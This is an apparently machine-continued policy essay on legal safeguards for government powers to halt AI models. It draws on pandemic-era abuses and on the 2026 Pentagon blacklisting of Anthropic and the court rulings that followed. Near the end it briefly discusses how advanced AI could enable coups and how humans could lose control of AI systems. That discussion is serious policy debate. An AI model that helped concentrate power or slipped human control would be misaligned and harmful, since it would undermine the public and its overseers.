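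Edgell and colleagues (2021) used these data in *Pandemic backsliding* and found no sign that governments with more violations had lower death rates. Autocracies probably undercounted their dead, which should have made the worst offenders look better than they were. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the abuses did not save lives.

### What governments did with pandemic powers

On 30 March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. It also made it a crime to spread falsehoods that hindered the pandemic response, punishable by up to five years in prison. In April the government used a decree to take business tax revenue from Göd, an opposition-run town with a large Samsung factory, and give it to the county, which Orbán's party controlled. Parliament ended the emergency in June but made it easier for the government to declare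 a medical emergency. In 2022, as the last pandemic emergency was about to end, the government declared another because of the war in Ukraine.

In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared the aftermath of natural disasters in countries with different emergency constitutions. More people died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Badly run countries may also be more likely to have such constitutions, so the comparison can't prove that the powers caused the extra deaths. It is still a reason to give officials who declare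 an AI emergency little power beyond halting a model.

Britain's abuses were milder and mostly concerned money. In spring 2020, officials opened a "high priority lane" for offers of protective equipment that came through ministers, MPs, peers and senior officials. The National Audit Office found that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the lane won contracts (9.5%), compared with 104 of the 14,892 outside it (0.7%). The High Court ruled in January 2022 that the lane was unlawful because it broke the duty to treat bidders equally. The court left the contracts in place because the two suppliers in the case would very likely have won them anyway.

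Michelle Mone, a Conservative peer, had recommended PPE Medpro, one of the companies in the lane. In October 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay £122 million for surgical gowns that it could not show were sterile. PPE Medpro had begun insolvency proceedings the day before, so taxpayers may recover little of the money.

Officials needed to sort the offers because they had thousands and too few people to read them, but they were wrong to sort by who had made the introduction. An AI body could easily make the same mistake with warnings. In June, Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary within a day of raising his concern about Fable. A small security firm with the same evidence might not have had a reply by then. The duty officer should therefore rank warnings by the evidence and record who sent each one.

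### How officials could abuse a halt power

A power to stop AI systems lends itself to at least five kinds of abuse:

- punishing a company that has annoyed the government, by halting its model over a fault that rival models share
- protecting a favoured company, by halting its competitor or ignoring its own faults
- silencing speech, for example by halting a chatbot shortly before an election because its political answers are "dangerous misinformation"
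- gaining private access, by threatening a halt unless a developer hands over an unreleased model or removes a restriction
- keeping a temporary restriction in force after the danger has passed

Ignoring a favoured company's faults is the hardest misuse to detect, because there is no order to challenge. Officials should therefore have to record each case in which testers recommended a halt and nobody ordered one. Testers could also run the same test on two rival models, to make it harder to single out one company. They could do this after the order, since Anthropic's comparison in June needed no special access to most of its competitors.

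### The blacklisting of Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government used a national security label against Anthropic during a dispute over how the Defense Department could use the company's AI model, Claude. The department had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

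On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the ground that it was essential to national security. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

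On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His department's four-page risk assessment is dated three days later. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable its model in the middle of a military operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

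Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* is the source for the appeals court dates.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March, after 17 days | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation, after 30 days |
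| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August, after 171 days | For the government, by two judges to one, on 25 September, after 200 days |
| What followed | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, partly because Michael had listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons its risk had risen. She also found that his main technical worry was wrong, because Anthropic cannot reach or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government's lawyers no longer claimed otherwise, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that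 the department tests each version and decides when to install it.

The majority in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing necessary tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law at issue in San Francisco concerns what an "adversary" might do, while the one in Washington covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. CCIA is a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its point about drafting holds whichever side was right. Anyone drafting a halt power should expect officials to interpret every verb in it as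 broadly as possible.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

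The administration argues that the military, not a supplier, must decide how it fights. Its lawyers said the department would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the terms silently. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. At the May hearing, two of the judges were receptive to a version of this argument, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

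That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and nobody disputes that it may. It doesn't explain why a company that supplies the army with boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported that part of Hegseth's order. The breadth of the ban and the email of 4 March make punishment the more convincing explanation, at least for the measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases.

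### Who controls the testers

Technical findings from testers with nothing to gain are a good defence against the use of emergency powers on a pretext, so it matters whom the testers answer to. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

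The White House did not respond to the agency's specific questions about CAISI, pointing instead to Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. In October, an unnamed White House official had said, in the report that Reuters relayed, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Some outsiders also think the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

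The coordination argument has some merit, because a tester's warnings are of little use if they reach nobody. But a direct telephone line would provide the same speed without changing who can promote or dismiss the staff. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders have no way to notice if it does while CAISI publishes nothing. Britain's AISI is also part of a ministry, but it publishes many of its results, so a minister who misrepresented them would be more likely to be caught.

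### What each safeguard costs in hours

Most safeguards can wait until after the order. The hours in the table are estimates for a body that already has its forms and telephone numbers ready.

| Safeguard | Hours added before the order | Can it follow the order? |
|---|---|---|
| One body finds the danger, another gives the order | About 1 | No, except for a partial halt of up to 24 hours |
| Written reasons | About 2, including one for the developer to reply | The one-page version comes first, the full version within three days |
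| Publication | None | Yes, within a week |
| Sunset clause | None | It takes effect later, but officials write the end date into the order |
| Court review | None, or roughly 4 to 24 if a judge must approve first | Yes, within five days |
| Renewal by the legislature | None | Yes, within 30 days |
| Compensation | None | Yes |
| Independent review | None | Yes, starting within 60 days |

The safeguards that come before action add about three hours. In the earlier example of an attack whose victims double every eight hours, a three-hour delay means about 30% more victims. The net harm should be smaller, because lawyers can write while testers are still working, and some of the delay improves accuracy.

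Aviation has long separated the body that investigates from the body that decides. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't ground aircraft or force the FAA to act, urged the FAA to require changes to the door. The FAA settled for the manufacturer's promise to make them voluntarily. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The board's advice was on record, so everyone could see that the FAA had ignored it. Separation is better at preventing baseless orders than at forcing necessary ones, provided the law forbids a full halt without the testers' signed finding.

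Written reasons are useful only if officials finish them before acting. Hegseth announced his decision first, and his staff then wrote a document to support it. The law required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He asserted this in his letter to Anthropic, but Lin found no evidence of which alternatives anyone had considered. The form for ordering a halt should therefore list the less intrusive measures by name, with space beside each to explain why it would fail.

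Anthropic could also have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to military systems in a short telephone call. Lin held that American officials may skip such a step only when there is real urgency, such as when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned, and that a general mention of national security is not enough. But the law is unsettled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company complains that Hegseth claimed urgency in a single sentence and that the judges in Washington treated the missing notice as harmless. Giving the developer an hour to reply would rarely take too long, and it would catch both honest and dishonest errors.

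Governments often miss publication deadlines. British rules required officials to publish details of contracts within 30 days, and in February 2021 the High Court ruled that the Health Secretary had unlawfully failed to do so for pandemic contracts. The government did not name the companies in the priority lane until that November. An automatic penalty would work better than a deadline alone. For example, a halt order could lapse unless officials publish it within a week, with details useful to attackers removed. Secrecy can also make people doubt the government's motives. Just Security observed in June that the unpublished order against Fable had led some people to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic. Secrecy is often unnecessary, too. When Anthropic sued over the designation, the government filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

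**Sunset clauses** have a mixed record. Britain let most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expire after two years, as planned. In the United States, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and within weeks used it to put climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended it six times, then moved several of its powers into ordinary law in 2017. Legislators find it hard to let a power lapse when they might be blamed for the next attack. Expiry dates should work better on individual halt orders, because the company and its customers will press for the order to end.

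Court review was slow even when judges hurried. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, many of them afraid of being associated with it. That pace was not unusual. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, a district judge blocked the seizure after three weeks and the Supreme Court ruled after eight.

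A law can set a faster timetable, such as the five days allowed for challenges to the FAA's emergency orders, but it can't stop judges from deferring to the government. The judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict. Judges would be more confident disagreeing with the government if they could call a technical expert who already had security clearance. A single court should hear every case, because in 2026 two courts ruled opposite ways on the same decision.

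A legislature can vote quickly after a government declares an emergency, as Canada's did in 2022. The government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February to clear truck drivers' protests, and banks froze about 280 accounts. The House of Commons voted to confirm the emergency a week later, and the government ended it two days after that. In the United States, by contrast, a president can renew a national emergency every year by signing a notice, and Congress needs enough votes to overcome a veto to end one. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A long AI halt should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it.

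The European Union set a good precedent for **compensation** after a food scare in 2011. That May, officials in Hamburg announced that Spanish cucumbers were spreading a deadly strain of *E. coli*, and shoppers across Europe stopped buying salad. Investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts grown from imported fenugreek seeds, and the EU eventually paid growers about €227 million. Payment after a wrongful halt is fair to those who lost money, but an institute that had to pay £200 million from its own budget for every mistake would hardly ever recommend a halt. The Treasury should pay instead, up to a cap, and should pay nothing to a developer that withheld evidence.

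Independent review of emergency powers needs a deadline to be useful. Canadian law requires an inquiry to begin within 60 days of an emergency's end and to report within 360. The judge who led the 2022 inquiry reported on time and concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that it had not. Canadians therefore had two public, reasoned accounts to compare within two years. Britain's Covid inquiry, by contrast, published its findings on the political decisions of 2020 more than five years after they were made. A reviewer could reasonably report within 90 days on a two-week halt ordered by an AI regulator.

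### Concentrated control or delay

Some people fear concentrated control over AI more than a slow response. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access leaves power with a few companies and agencies, and that governments can use safety measures to discipline firms. It also questions whether restrictions gain much time, citing an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. It favors fixing vulnerable software instead, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

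*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), describes a worse danger. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but advanced AI could do much of their work without refusing orders. A leader with broad emergency power to halt AI systems could shut down every capable system except the one loyal to that leader.

Others think the greater danger is that governments will act too late. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments should build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development. A company can restart a model that was wrongly halted, but no court or inquiry could undo a permanent loss of human control over an AI system. Opponents can reply that a country may not recover from a coup either.

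The disagreement depends partly on facts that nobody yet knows, such as how fast a loss of control would unfold and whether a halt would still matter once similar open models were available. It also depends on whom people trust. Someone who thinks the companies are reckless will worry that the government can't stop them, while someone who watched the events of February may worry more about the government having that power.

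The two dangers of a halt order, delay and government control, mostly arise at different times. Delay does its harm in the first hours or days, while control becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. A government could therefore let officials act fast for 48 hours and make each extension harder to get. This compromise would do little for those who want to stop AI development for years, and officials could use even a 48-hour power to threaten companies. Hegseth used threats to apply pressure for three days before he signed anything. Officials should have to log every time they mention a halt to a developer, and should never raise one while negotiating a contract.

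### Why having no halt law is not safer

Governments can act against AI developers even if legislators never create a halt power. The US government had no such power in 2026 but still acted against Anthropic twice, with a procurement label in February and export controls in June. Just Security warned after the June order that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department might be able to use only one-off private directives. Such directives have few of the safeguards in the table. The procurement law used in February at least required a written determination and notice to Congress. Lin could strike down the February designation partly because Congress had written conditions into the law that she could enforce.

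The best objection to a new emergency power is that it would add to the existing ones, and officials would choose whichever law had the weakest checks. British ministers arguably did this in 2020. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers instead imposed the lockdown under the 1984 public health act, and the House of Commons did not approve the regulations until 4 May, more than five weeks after they took effect. The government argued that the Civil Contingencies Act is for emergencies that no other law can handle.

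Legislators can reduce this risk by making the halt law the only lawful way to stop an AI system on safety grounds. Governments do not always follow such clauses. In 1978 Congress made its surveillance laws the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence purposes inside the United States, and after September 2001 the Bush administration secretly bypassed them. But such clauses give judges a firmer basis for ruling against the government. Truman lost the steel case partly because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize factories in labour disputes. Congress has not yet made any such choice about halting AI, so officials can still argue that a law written for smuggled technology or foreign saboteurs gives them the authority to do it.
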